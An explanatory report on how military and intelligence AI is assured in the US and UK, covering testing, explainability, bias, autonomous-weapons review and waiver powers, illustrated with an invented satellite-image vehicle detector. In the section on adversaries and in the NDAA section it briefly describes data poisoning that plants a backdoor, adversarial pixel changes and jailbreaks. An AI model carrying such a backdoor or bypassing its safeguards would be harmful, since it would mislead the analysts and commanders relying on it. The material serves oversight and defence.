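# AI assurance for national-security systems: how safety testing, explainability and bias detection are combined

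## What is AI assurance, and why do national-security systems have their own rules?

AI assurance means gathering and judging evidence, throughout an AI system's life, that the system is fit for a stated use. Armed forces and intelligence agencies need it because they increasingly rely on software that learns its behaviour from data, and the checks developed for ordinary software work less well on it. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), traces the word "assurance" to accountancy and describes civil AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is.

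In an invented but typical example, a detector scans satellite and drone images for what look like military vehicles. It draws a box around each candidate and gives it a score between 0 and 1. Boxes that score above a chosen threshold appear on the screen of a human analyst, who accepts or rejects them, and a commander may act on the ones she accepts. The system is this whole chain, including the camera, the trained model, the threshold and the analyst. Systems of this type are common enough that the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) lists object-detection software for surveillance and reconnaissance first among the systems covered by the ministry's AI directive.

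In the United States, the most explicit definition comes from the Department of Defense (which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025). Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* for the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), together with two research organisations, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The framework defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, "while operating within its defined scope", will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle. This definition accepts that some risk will remain. The more people depend on a system, the stronger the grounds for confidence must be, a principle that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence took from an international engineering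 standard in *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*.

### How assurance differs from testing, auditing and certification

Most of the evidence for assurance comes from testing. In a test, engineers collect data on how the system behaves, for example by running the detector on 2,000 images it has never processed and counting the vehicles it misses. In an evaluation, they judge that count against a stated criterion. Whether a brigade should use the detector next month in another country also depends on where the test images came from, how the analysts work, what happens after a mistake and who has agreed to carry the risk. Assurance covers these questions as well as the test results.

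An audit is narrower, because the auditor, often an outsider, examines one thing to answer a fixed question. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology distinguishes bias audits, which look for unfair bias in a system's inputs and outputs, from compliance audits, which check whether conduct follows internal policy and the law. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats auditing as one specialism within a wider assurance profession.

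Certification is a formal statement that a product, process or person meets a published standard, and accreditation is a check that the body issuing certificates is competent to do so. The UK government considered certifying the processes that assurance firms use but decided the market was not ready. Certification is static, while good practice for AI is still developing, so a certificate might imply a consensus that does not exist.

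Powell and Oswald interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia for *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024), and found agreement that assurance does not mean eliminating risk or ranking systems against one another. One government interviewee said that some national-security decision-makers had stopped using the word because it can create false confidence when nobody spells out the remaining risk. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) gives a good rule of thumb for avoiding this in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021): assessors should try to make the system misbehave, and if they find nothing at all against it, they should suspect that they have not looked hard enough.

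### Claims, operating conditions and residual risk

Assessors set out their reasoning in an assurance case, a structured document that links a claim about the system to evidence through an explicit argument. For the detector, the claim might be that it finds at least nine in ten armoured vehicles in clear daylight images of desert. The evidence is a test result, and the argument is the reason to believe the test images resemble the ones the analyst will receive. The argument is the easiest part to skip. Powell and Oswald found that model cards, the standard documents in which developers describe a model, typically have a single space for both claims and evidence, which suppliers tend to use to pitch their product.

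"Clear daylight images of desert" describes part of an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as terrain, weather, sensors and users, for which engineers designed and tested the system. The UK Ministry of Defence warns its staff not to expect reliable behaviour outside that domain or error-free behaviour inside it. A system can leave its domain even if its software stays the same. If snow falls, or a unit switches to a cheaper drone camera, the nine-in-ten figure no longer applies to the images the analyst sees. Armed forces that buy civil robots and autonomous vehicles face the same problem from the start, because the makers probably designed them for milder conditions. The ministry calls this difference in conditions the "military delta" and requires its teams to identify it and test for lost performance.

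Verification means checking that a system meets its requirements, and validation means checking that it meets its users' needs. A system can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose the specification allows the detector to raise a false alarm on one empty image tile in a hundred, and tests confirm that it stays within that limit. If only one tile in 10,000 contains a vehicle of interest, the analyst will still see about 100 false marks for every real one, and she may well stop paying attention to them.

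Verification is harder for learned software. Engineers normally break a broad intention down into precise requirements and check each one. To teach software to recognise a tank from above, developers use thousands of labelled images instead of a precise rule, which is why Dstl describes training data as a partial expression of the requirements. A gap in the images is therefore a gap in the specification, and test images from the same collection will not reveal it.

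Kapusta and colleagues, following the Pentagon's system-safety standard, define risk as the severity of a mishap combined with its probability. Residual risk is what remains once controls are in place and working. The main control on the detector is the analyst. If she rejects 19 of every 20 false marks, the residual risk comes from the one she accepts. The UK Ministry of Defence uses residual risk to decide how senior an official must approve a system. That is sensible, but it depends heavily on the controls working as well as assumed. A programme that overrates its analysts' vigilance will understate the residual risk, and the decision may go to someone too junior. This is a practical concern, since the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence noted that people over-trust machines in some settings and under-trust them in others.

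### Safety, explainability and three senses of bias

Safety is freedom from unacceptable levels of harm, whether the harm comes from failure, misuse or attack. Because weapons are meant to do harm, the UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes harmful effects from intended military effects. Under this distinction, a strike on a farm lorry is a safety failure, but a lawful strike on a tank that the detector marked correctly is not.

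Explainability is how far a system's makers and operators can give the relevant people usable reasons for its outputs. An engineer who wants to know why the detector marks haystacks needs a different explanation from the analyst, who has ten seconds for each box. Kapusta and colleagues count explainability as a possible control on risk, because a user who understands an output may avoid acting on a wrong one. The UK Ministry of Defence is more reserved, accepting that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision and relying in that case on evidence of overall performance.

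Bias is systematic error that falls unevenly on groups, conditions or viewpoints. People in this field use the word for at least three different problems.

Statistical bias means that error rates differ between conditions. The detector might miss 5% of vehicles on sand and 30% on snow because most of its training images came from deserts. This matters even if no group of people is treated unfairly, because a commander in the north gets worse information and may not know it.

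Unfair bias means treating a group of people worse than others. The UK Ministry of Defence attributes it to skewed data and designers' subconscious assumptions, and counts discrimination against people with protected characteristics, such as race and sex, among the harms. Unfair bias is an obvious risk in a language model that helps sort personnel files, but the detector can produce it too. If the farmers of one district drive the same pickup trucks that a militia favours, the detector will falsely mark the farmers' trucks.

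A language model that summarises foreign news for an intelligence agency may favour one party's or government's framing while getting each fact right, so a test of factual accuracy can miss this political slant. There is also no agreed neutral point from which to measure it.

Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. Training the detector on more snow images would even out its error rates across terrain but would not help the pickup drivers. Some bias is deliberate, as when designers set a lower threshold for missile launchers than for trucks because missing a launcher does more harm than a false alarm. The UK Ministry of Defence requires its teams to consider the harms of intentional bias as well.

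### What national security changes

Much of this would also apply to a detector that counts cars for a supermarket chain. The biggest difference is probably that a national-security system has an enemy who may try to defeat it. Test results predict a detector's performance only if later images resemble the test images, and an opponent can change those later images with decoys, camouflage nets or a carefully painted pattern. Kapusta and colleagues list small pixel changes that fool image classifiers, deceptive data fed to military decision aids, and the poisoning of training data. Poisoning is especially hard to test for. Dstl explains that an attacker needs to alter only a small part of a dataset to plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that changes the model's behaviour in very specific circumstances. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include those circumstances. A government interviewee told Powell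 and Oswald that existing British work on civil assurance did not deal adequately with attacks by adversaries.

Secrecy limits who can check national-security AI systems. Under the UK Ministry of Defence directive, a model built from classified data must carry at least the same classification as the data, and perhaps a higher one, because many less sensitive pieces of information can be more sensitive when combined. The test images and scores are often secret too, in which case outside researchers cannot repeat the tests and a supplier may never learn how its product failed. Powell and Oswald report that suppliers also often withhold information to protect trade secrets, which leaves government assessors with less evidence than they want.

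The events that matter most also have the fewest examples. Suppose an agency has 30 images of a rare missile launcher and the detector finds all 30. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of a perfect score on n images is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives a miss rate of roughly 3/n, so a detector that misses almost one launcher in ten could still get a perfect score. To show a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence, the agency would need about 300 images and no misses, and the images would have to be independent of one another and typical of real use. Developers can fill the gap with simulated images, but the UK Ministry of Defence advises care because a model may pick up on features of an artificial image that a person would not notice.

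A false mark from the detector can also lead to a missile strike, and errors in other systems can put someone on a watch list or in a cell. Some of these outcomes are irreversible, which is a reason to require stronger evidence before use. But delay can mean lost opportunities, and Dstl counts using a system too late as a failure of assurance, along with using an unsafe system too early. Political pressure in Washington currently favours speed. In June 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a presidential memorandum to that effect.

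Finally, people affected by national-security AI can seldom complain. Britain's civil policy includes a principle of contestability and redress, which lets people challenge a harmful AI decision where appropriate, but a lorry driver under a drone does not know that the detector exists. US federal agencies must keep an inventory of their AI uses, but *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from OMB, the White House budget office, leaves out AI in national-security systems and in the intelligence community. The White House's separate rules for national-security systems, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), created no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. There are partial exceptions. The UK Ministry of Defence requires clearly signposted avenues for redress where AI may affect human well-being,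 and the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called for appeals and grievance processes. The lack of complaints is a practical problem as well as a moral one, because complaints are one of the main ways civil developers learn about errors their tests missed.

### Which systems count in US law

US law draws the boundary by function. Under section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code, whose wording the standards institute NIST reproduces in its glossary, a national security system is an information system that an agency, or a contractor or other organisation on its behalf, uses or operates, and that meets one of these conditions:

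- it involves intelligence activities;
- it involves cryptologic activities related to national security;
- it involves command and control of military forces;
- it involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system;
- it is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions, leaving aside routine business applications such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management;
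- special procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

The detector qualifies under the first condition if an intelligence agency runs it, and very likely under the fifth if an army does. The Pentagon's ordinary payroll software does not qualify. But the exception for routine business applies only to the fifth condition, so a payroll system for undercover officers could still qualify because it contains classified information.

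Civil AI rules usually exempt national-security systems. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, by the law firm Wiley, notes this exemption in the current federal memorandum on agencies' use of AI. The exemption predates that memorandum. When members of the public raised concerns about it, OMB (2024) agreed that the risks of AI in national-security systems had to be managed, but replied that the executive order behind its guidance had left those systems to a separate national security memorandum.

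## What do US rules require of military and intelligence AI?

President Trump rescinded that memorandum on 5 June 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), mostly directs officials to write new rules, and by early December the main new rules did not seem to be public. The US requirements for military and intelligence AI are therefore spread across documents from different years and administrations, some of which cite others that no longer apply.

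A rule's force depends on who issued it. Statutes bind the agencies they cover until Congress amends them, and a presidential memorandum binds agencies until a president withdraws it. Directives from the Pentagon or the Director of National Intelligence bind their own organisations, but senior officials can usually grant waivers. Senior leaders also issue principles and strategies, but most are too general to check whether a particular programme has complied, and toolkits are only advisory.

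### From five principles to 64 tasks

The Pentagon's general policy on AI begins with five ethical principles, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020:

- Responsible: staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for how they develop and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
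- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

Safety testing roughly corresponds to the "reliable" principle, explainability to "traceable" and bias detection to "equitable". A programme could satisfy the traceability principle with good records and well-trained engineers, yet be unable to explain why its detector marked a particular haystack. The equity principle doesn't specify which kind of bias it covers, so it could apply to a detector that does badly on snow as well as to one that falsely marks farmers' pickup trucks.

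GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from Congress's audit office, describes how the Pentagon turned the principles into its Responsible AI programme. In May 2021 the deputy secretary set out six tenets: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, a responsible AI ecosystem, and the AI workforce. These concern the organisation more than any one system. Warfighter trust is the closest to assurance because it covers operator training and a framework for testing.

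In 2022 an implementation pathway divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office. The CDAO writes the guidance, while the military services and defence agencies do the work and find the staff and resources. One of their first completed tasks was naming or hiring a Responsible AI lead. That may be useful, but appointing a lead does not give a programme manager a pass mark that a system must reach before anyone may use it. The pathway justified the whole effort partly on the grounds that people adopt a system sooner if they trust it.

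### The senior review for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, is much more specific. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter issued it as deputy secretary in November 2012. The Pentagon issued the current version in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The satellite-image detector falls outside that definition as long as an analyst and a commander review its detections before anyone fires a missile. If engineers put the same model on a drone that picks out and attacks lorries by itself, the programme normally needs senior approval twice.

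*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the two steps. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The directive also requires rigorous verification and validation and realistic testing, so the second group should have results to review. Some weapons are exempt, including certain defences that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision.

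The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is commonly misread as requiring a person to trigger every use of force. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person may assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

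The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Under section 1061 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any such waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. Earlier acts require a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These provisions require the Pentagon to report on the review but not to keep it, so a secretary could weaken it and brief Congress afterwards.

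The June 2026 memorandum ordered an update to the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, by 3 September. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the Pentagon in a letter how it would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment. In late July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions without overhauling them. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force. Congress may also step in. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved provisions on the subject.

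### What the 2024 framework required

The most detailed US rules for AI outside weapons were in the framework that the White House issued in October 2024 alongside the now rescinded memorandum. Later documents still draw on these rules. The framework applied to AI that formed part of a national-security system, whether new or already in use. It did not cover autonomous weapons, which remained under Directive 3000.09.

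It banned nine uses of AI. Some bans largely repeated existing law, such as the one on unlawfully disadvantaging people because of their race, sex or religion. Others went further and barred agencies from inferring someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, letting AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status, or removing the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

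Two of the bans were in effect assurance requirements. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if they had tested it rigorously within well-defined uses, throughout its life, and trained staff oversaw the estimates. They also had to include a warning to readers when they circulated intelligence analysis based solely on AI output. The casualty rule would not cover a detector that only finds trucks, but it would cover one that also counts the people standing near them.

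A second category, high-impact uses, was legal but carried extra duties. A use was high-impact if the AI's output served as a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to interests such as national security, civil rights or safety. The framework presumed that real-time biometric tracking for military or police action, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, and a few other activities were high-impact. Target detection was not on the list, so an agency would have had to apply the general definition itself. It could have argued that the analyst's judgment, rather than the AI's detection, was the principal basis for a strike. The strength of that argument would depend on how often the analyst overruled the AI.

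Agencies had to follow minimum practices for high-impact uses, starting with a written assessment of purpose, benefits, risks and data quality. They could not use a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks.

The framework's testing requirements were fairly demanding. Agencies had to test a system in a realistic context and could not use it unless the tests confirmed that it worked and that its risks were under control. Where feasible, a reviewer not directly involved in development had to evaluate the system for its specific purpose and planned deployment. Agencies had to keep testing and monitoring the system after deployment and share the results with its operators.

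Agencies had to look for factors that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, including significant differences in accuracy, precision or reliability between demographic groups. That wording fits the example of the pickup drivers better than the example of the snow. Uneven performance across terrain fell under the data assessment, which required agencies to document whether their data covered the range of inputs the system might meet in the real world. Neither requirement would have caught a political slant in a language model's summaries.

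The practices on human understanding dealt mostly with operators, who needed training on the specific system, including its limits and expected failures, as well as a general knowledge of how it worked. Agencies also had to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough thought. No minimum practice for high-impact AI required a system to give reasons for an individual output.

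Agencies had these duties and a few more for AI that affected federal staff, for example in hiring or medical diagnosis. They had to tell employees when AI had informed an adverse decision about them and, where practicable, offer a human review.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any minimum practice for a particular system for up to a year, and then renew the waiver. The officer first had to determine in writing that compliance would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The agency's leadership received notice of the waiver immediately, and the president's national security adviser received it within three days. The adviser also received a yearly inventory of high-impact uses. The public was to receive little more than annual totals of waivers from the Pentagon and the intelligence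 community.

### Whether the framework still applies

The framework is almost certainly no longer in force. The June 2026 memorandum "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, so there is slight doubt. But the framework's own text describes it as fulfilling a section of National Security Memorandum-25, so "associated guidance" very likely includes it.

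A replacement policy should already exist, because the White House gave the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and OMB 90 days to issue one on governing AI in national-security systems. It told them to keep the policy consistent with the civil rules where appropriate. Those rules set minimum practices for high-impact AI, so the new policy could restore some of the lost requirements. No such policy appears to be public. The order also called for a classified annex, so some of the new rules may stay secret permanently.

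In the meantime, the direction comes from the memorandum, which retains testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines a robust system as one that maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, this goes beyond the usual practice of vouching for a system only within its operational design domain. The detector would have to keep working when it snows, or at least get worse in a way that its makers have measured.

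The new memorandum drops the list of banned uses and all mention of demographic error rates and automation bias. It uses the word "bias" only in "ideological bias", which agencies may not build into AI. It does not mention explainability, but it orders a training curriculum that covers the limitations of AI. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) justified the change by saying that the old memorandum had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and fostered dependence on single vendors.

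Observers disagree about the memorandum. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies now have little guidance on how to protect constitutional rights in practice. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, took the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as signs that the administration had become more cautious. Both readings can be right, because the new text is stricter than the administration's previous policy about whether the government can control its AI, but much vaguer than the 2024 framework about the people on whom the government uses it.

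The memorandum also calls for a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, and for standard methods of testing and evaluation. Both were due within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. Outsiders may see only part of the test methods, because the memorandum provides for them at "appropriate classification levels".

### The intelligence agencies and their missing standard

Intelligence agencies have their own directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The outgoing director signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office, and the new administration made technical amendments. Each agency must audit its AI periodically, record every model in a central registry once one exists, and keep testing for unexpected shifts in performance. Staff must be able to review, challenge and reject an AI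 system's recommendations.

The directive is also more careful than most in distinguishing two kinds of bias. It prohibits unlawful discriminatory bias and leaves analytic bias, meaning slanted intelligence judgments, to the intelligence community's existing standards for analysts. A skewed watch-list model and a skewed summary of foreign news would therefore go to different specialists, which seems sensible.

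The directive's weak point is its reliance on the 2024 White House documents. It calls for a common risk-management framework that must include, at a minimum, the use restrictions and minimum practices in those documents. One can argue either that ODNI adopted those practices as its own, so they still apply although the originals are no longer in force, or that nothing remains to incorporate. The June memorandum tells agencies to align their policies with the new guidance once it appears, so the question stays open until then unless ODNI has already revised the directive.

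The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, included two assurance tasks, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. The Pentagon was to work with NIST to refine its frameworks for responsible and generative AI, which come with toolkits for programme teams. ODNI was to publish an intelligence-community standard on AI assurance under its directive.

Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (March 2026) reported that ODNI was still developing a policy framework and standards to speed up AI adoption. ODNI does not appear to have published an assurance standard since. It may have circulated one internally, but suppliers and outside researchers would not be able to see or use it.

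*Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the director to maintain rules on how agencies buy, build and use AI. Those rules must follow ODNI's guidance on AI ethics. Because this duty is set by statute, it remains whatever happens to the presidential documents.

### The January 2026 strategy

Within six months, a new AI strategy superseded the Pentagon's half of the Action Plan's request. Secretary Pete Hegseth of the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon, signed the strategy on 9 January 2026. The 2022 pathway had treated assurance as a way to speed adoption, but the new strategy tells staff that moving too slowly is riskier than fielding AI with "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

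One sentence in it orders the removal of "blockers" to a series of activities that includes test and evaluation. This could mean removing obstacles to testing, or treating testing itself as an obstacle. The series ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests the second reading.

Hegseth also redefined Responsible AI to mean using models that are free of ideological "tuning" and of suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Neither condition concerns how often a target detector is wrong or whether its operators understand it. The strategy does not repeal the five principles, and in October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the way the Pentagon implements them. But the CDAO must bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, so what the principles require in practice may change even if their names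 do not.

The strategy's most important provision for assurance is probably its Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The 2024 framework had required a written finding for each waiver, a one-year limit and a published total, but the strategy sets no such conditions for the board. As written, the board's power extends to Directive 3000.09, although that directive reserves waivers for the deputy secretary, and the strategy does not settle which rule prevails.

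The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board. GAO notes that in August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under the same official. The office that oversees Responsible AI therefore works for the official responsible for waiving its rules. This might make decisions quick and well informed, but it also means that a CDAO assessor who objects to a waiver is challenging a board set up by her own boss.

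The CDAO must measure how fast projects deploy, how much people use AI systems and how those systems affect missions. Decisions about future funding will depend mainly on the measures of use and effect. A detector that thousands of analysts open every day will therefore look like a success even if it misses trucks, unless the measure of mission effect counts those misses.

### What Congress has put into law

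The board cannot waive statutes, so the fiscal year 2026 authorization act, the yearly law that sets defence policy, is unusually important. It took effect on 18 December 2025, three weeks before the strategy. Its main assurance provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), requires the Pentagon to form a team under the head of the CDAO and write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, documentation and security requirements, and compliance with ethical principles. The team was due by 1 June 2026 and the framework is due a year later. The Pentagon then has until 1 January 2028 to assess all its major AI systems.

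The words "bias" and "explainability" do not appear in the section. Both are covered through its reference to "ethical principles", which the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) interprets as the principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. If that is correct, Congress has given those principles some protection from the Barrier Removal Board. This protection is weak because the statute does not list the principles and a secretary could adopt different ones.

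Congress was more explicit with the intelligence agencies. Section 6603 of the same act calls for policies on testing standards that evaluate, among other qualities, the safety, fairness and transparency of AI in common uses. This nearly combines all three kinds of evidence in one legal requirement, though the agencies still have to decide what counts as fair or transparent.

Other provisions deal with security and oversight. Section 1512 requires a policy against threats such as data poisoning and jailbreaks (inputs that cause a model to bypass its safeguards). Section 1507 bars the Pentagon from eliminating certain red teams that support operational testing unless it first gives Congress a certification. Section 1513 requires security standards for AI suppliers, and Basumallik and colleagues point out that it also requires the Pentagon to weigh lower risk against slower development. The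 January strategy had seemingly settled that question in favour of speed. Section 1535 creates a senior committee on advanced AI, whose report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. By the end of June 2026, there was no public sign that the committee had met.

Basumallik and colleagues criticize section 1533 for setting no performance thresholds and leaving terms such as "governance structures" undefined, which will make it hard for Congress to tell whether the team has done its job. They also consider it slow, since companies will release many new models before the first assessments are due. They acknowledge, however, that fixed thresholds in a statute would become outdated. The briefings that the Pentagon must give after each milestone at least let Congress ask questions during the process.

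The definition of a "major" system may matter more. Section 1533 requires the assessment only for systems that at least 500 people in the Pentagon use each year, that support military operations or other departmental functions, and that are tied to information systems whose compromise would do serious harm. Systems still in research or testing are exempt. According to GAO, the Pentagon had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, but it is unknown how many meet the 500-user threshold. An office chatbot easily could, but a target detector that sixty analysts use to choose what an army strikes would not, so the section would not require an assessment of it.

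## What does the UK defence directive require, and how do allies differ?

The UK Ministry of Defence directive, Joint Service Publication 936, generally covers any AI that the ministry develops or buys for a specific defence need. Under it, the target detector would need a risk rating and an approval even if only one analyst used it. The directive also covers a language model in a human-resources system, but not web search, predictive text on phones or office assistants whose output carries little risk.

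The directive is internal policy with no statutory basis. It binds staff of the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, but not MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, which answer to other ministers. Part 1, published in November 2024, contains the requirements. The ministry planned a Part 2 with guidance on meeting them.

Unlike the 2024 White House framework, the directive has no list of banned uses. The ministry argues that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does, and that teams could probably deliver most concepts responsibly by following the rules. This makes the directive flexible but harder for outsiders to enforce than a list of bans, because a breach may only show up in evidence about one particular system.

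### Five principles, "must" and "should"

The directive's five principles come from an earlier policy paper, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022):

- Human-centricity: teams assess the system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life.
- Responsibility: identified people answer for what the system does and have a clear means of controlling it.
- Understanding: the relevant people understand the system and its outputs well enough, and designers build in ways for them to do so.
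- Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge actively reduce the risk of unexpected or unintended biases and harms.
- Reliability: the team can demonstrate that the system is reliable, robust and secure.

Most of the UK's principles resemble the Pentagon's, but human-centricity has no close American counterpart. Under this principle, the UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to identify everyone a system affects, including civilians and the targets of military action.

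The directive turns the principles into duties, using "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice that teams apply as far as they can. Teams must analyse their data, learning algorithms and models for unwanted bias that could cause harm. They must also work out how much each group of users needs to understand. They should give those users suitable explanations, and should design models that people can interpret and that report their own uncertainty, but these steps are not compulsory. This fits the ministry's view that testing can largely make up for missing explanations, though it is weaker than the principle of understanding, which makes such mechanisms compulsory. A detector could probably comply without ever giving a reason for marking a haystack, but it could not comply if nobody had checked it for bias.

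A team that can't meet a "must" requirement because of the nature of its AI may "tailor" the directive, provided it assesses and manages the extra risk. Part 1 sets no time limit on tailoring, whereas waivers under the 2024 White House framework last one year. The cover note describes the whole directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. Teams that fall short are to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

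### The evidence a team must produce

A team starts with a hazard analysis, which must identify the dangers that using AI introduces, including failures in the data. Suppose the camera lens gets dirty and the detector stops finding anything. The analyst would see an image with no boxes, just as if the desert were empty. The team must report a hazard like this to the engineers responsible for the safety of the whole system, who might then require the software to warn the analyst when image quality drops.

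The team must also define performance targets and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. If the AI replaces people or older software, the team must consider whether the old targets are still acceptable. The directive suggests that it may then be enough to show that the new system is "globally at least equivalent", a safety principle meaning that it is at least as good overall as what it replaces.

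A detector that matches or beats human analysts overall can still be statistically biased. Suppose analysts working alone miss 15% of vehicles on any terrain, and the detector misses 5% on sand and 30% on snow. If four in five images show sand, the detector misses 10% overall and comfortably passes. But for the commander in the north, where the terrain is snow, it misses twice as many vehicles as the analysts did. The directive separately requires teams to look for bias, which might reveal the problem, but only if they break down their results by terrain and treat the northern commander's losses as a harm.

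#### Three sets of data

For machine learning, the UK Ministry of Defence requires three separate sets of data. The model learns from the training data. Developers use the test data to decide when the model has learned enough, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the finished model independently. (Machine-learning engineers usually call the second set "validation data", which causes some confusion.)

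Developers need the third set because they check the test score repeatedly. If they try forty versions of the detector and keep the one with the best score, part of its lead will be luck with those images. A fresh set removes that advantage. The ministry also recommends collecting the verification data separately where possible, because otherwise all three sets could share the same gaps.

The data should also have four properties, which the ministry took from a 2021 survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson:

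- Relevant: it suits the behaviour that the team wants within the operational design domain.
- Complete: it covers the range of inputs the system could meet and reflects how they occur in the real world.
- Balanced: it includes enough examples of rare but important classes, which may mean including more of them than the real world would supply.
- Accurate: it reflects the real application, with correct labels and with images from sensors like those on the finished system.

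Completeness and balance can conflict. To train a detector to recognise vehicles, a team may build a dataset in which half the image tiles contain one. If the detector finds nine vehicles in ten and raises a false alarm on one empty tile in a hundred, about 99% of the tiles it flags in that dataset will contain a vehicle. In the field, where perhaps one tile in 10,000 contains a vehicle, the same detector will be right about fewer than 1% of the tiles it flags, because there are far more empty tiles to trigger false alarms.

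The directive could make this mistake more likely, because it says that when a team splits a dataset into three, each part should have the same characteristics as the original. A careful team would balance its training data, then either verify the model on a realistic mix or correct the results for the difference.

Teams must also assure and record the provenance of their data, including suppliers' data, from the point of collection onwards. This is partly to defend against data poisoning.

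#### Inside, at the edge and outside

Teams must demonstrate the system's performance across its operational design domain, including at the domain's boundaries and in realistic edge cases. A detector designed for clear daylight, for example, must be tested at dusk and in light haze as well as at noon.

Outside the domain, the team must show that the system behaves safely, but not that it still works well. A tank detector designed for daylight can fail to find tanks at midnight, as long as it doesn't present a black image as an empty desert. A message that conditions are unsuitable might be enough. This requirement is more modest than the robustness sought in the June 2026 White House memorandum, and easier to test. Because nobody can list every condition outside the domain, the directive limits the duty to inputs that a team can reasonably expect, which will often include deliberate interference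 by an enemy.

#### Updates and use

Developers must redo much of this work after an update. When they retrain the detector on images of snow, they must test how well it works in snow and also run regression tests, which check that it still works in the conditions it handled before. Neural networks can lose an earlier ability while learning a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The updated detector might find more vehicles in the north but fewer in the desert, where most of the brigade is still stationed.

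Once the system is in use, its operators must monitor whether conditions remain inside the approved domain and whether performance remains acceptable. Conditions are fairly easy to monitor, since a unit knows when it has snowed or when someone has changed the camera. Performance is much harder. The analyst's rejections give a running count of false alarms, but a vehicle that both she and the detector missed leaves no record. Unless someone re-examines a sample of the unmarked images, monitoring will not measure missed vehicles, which are the more dangerous kind of error.

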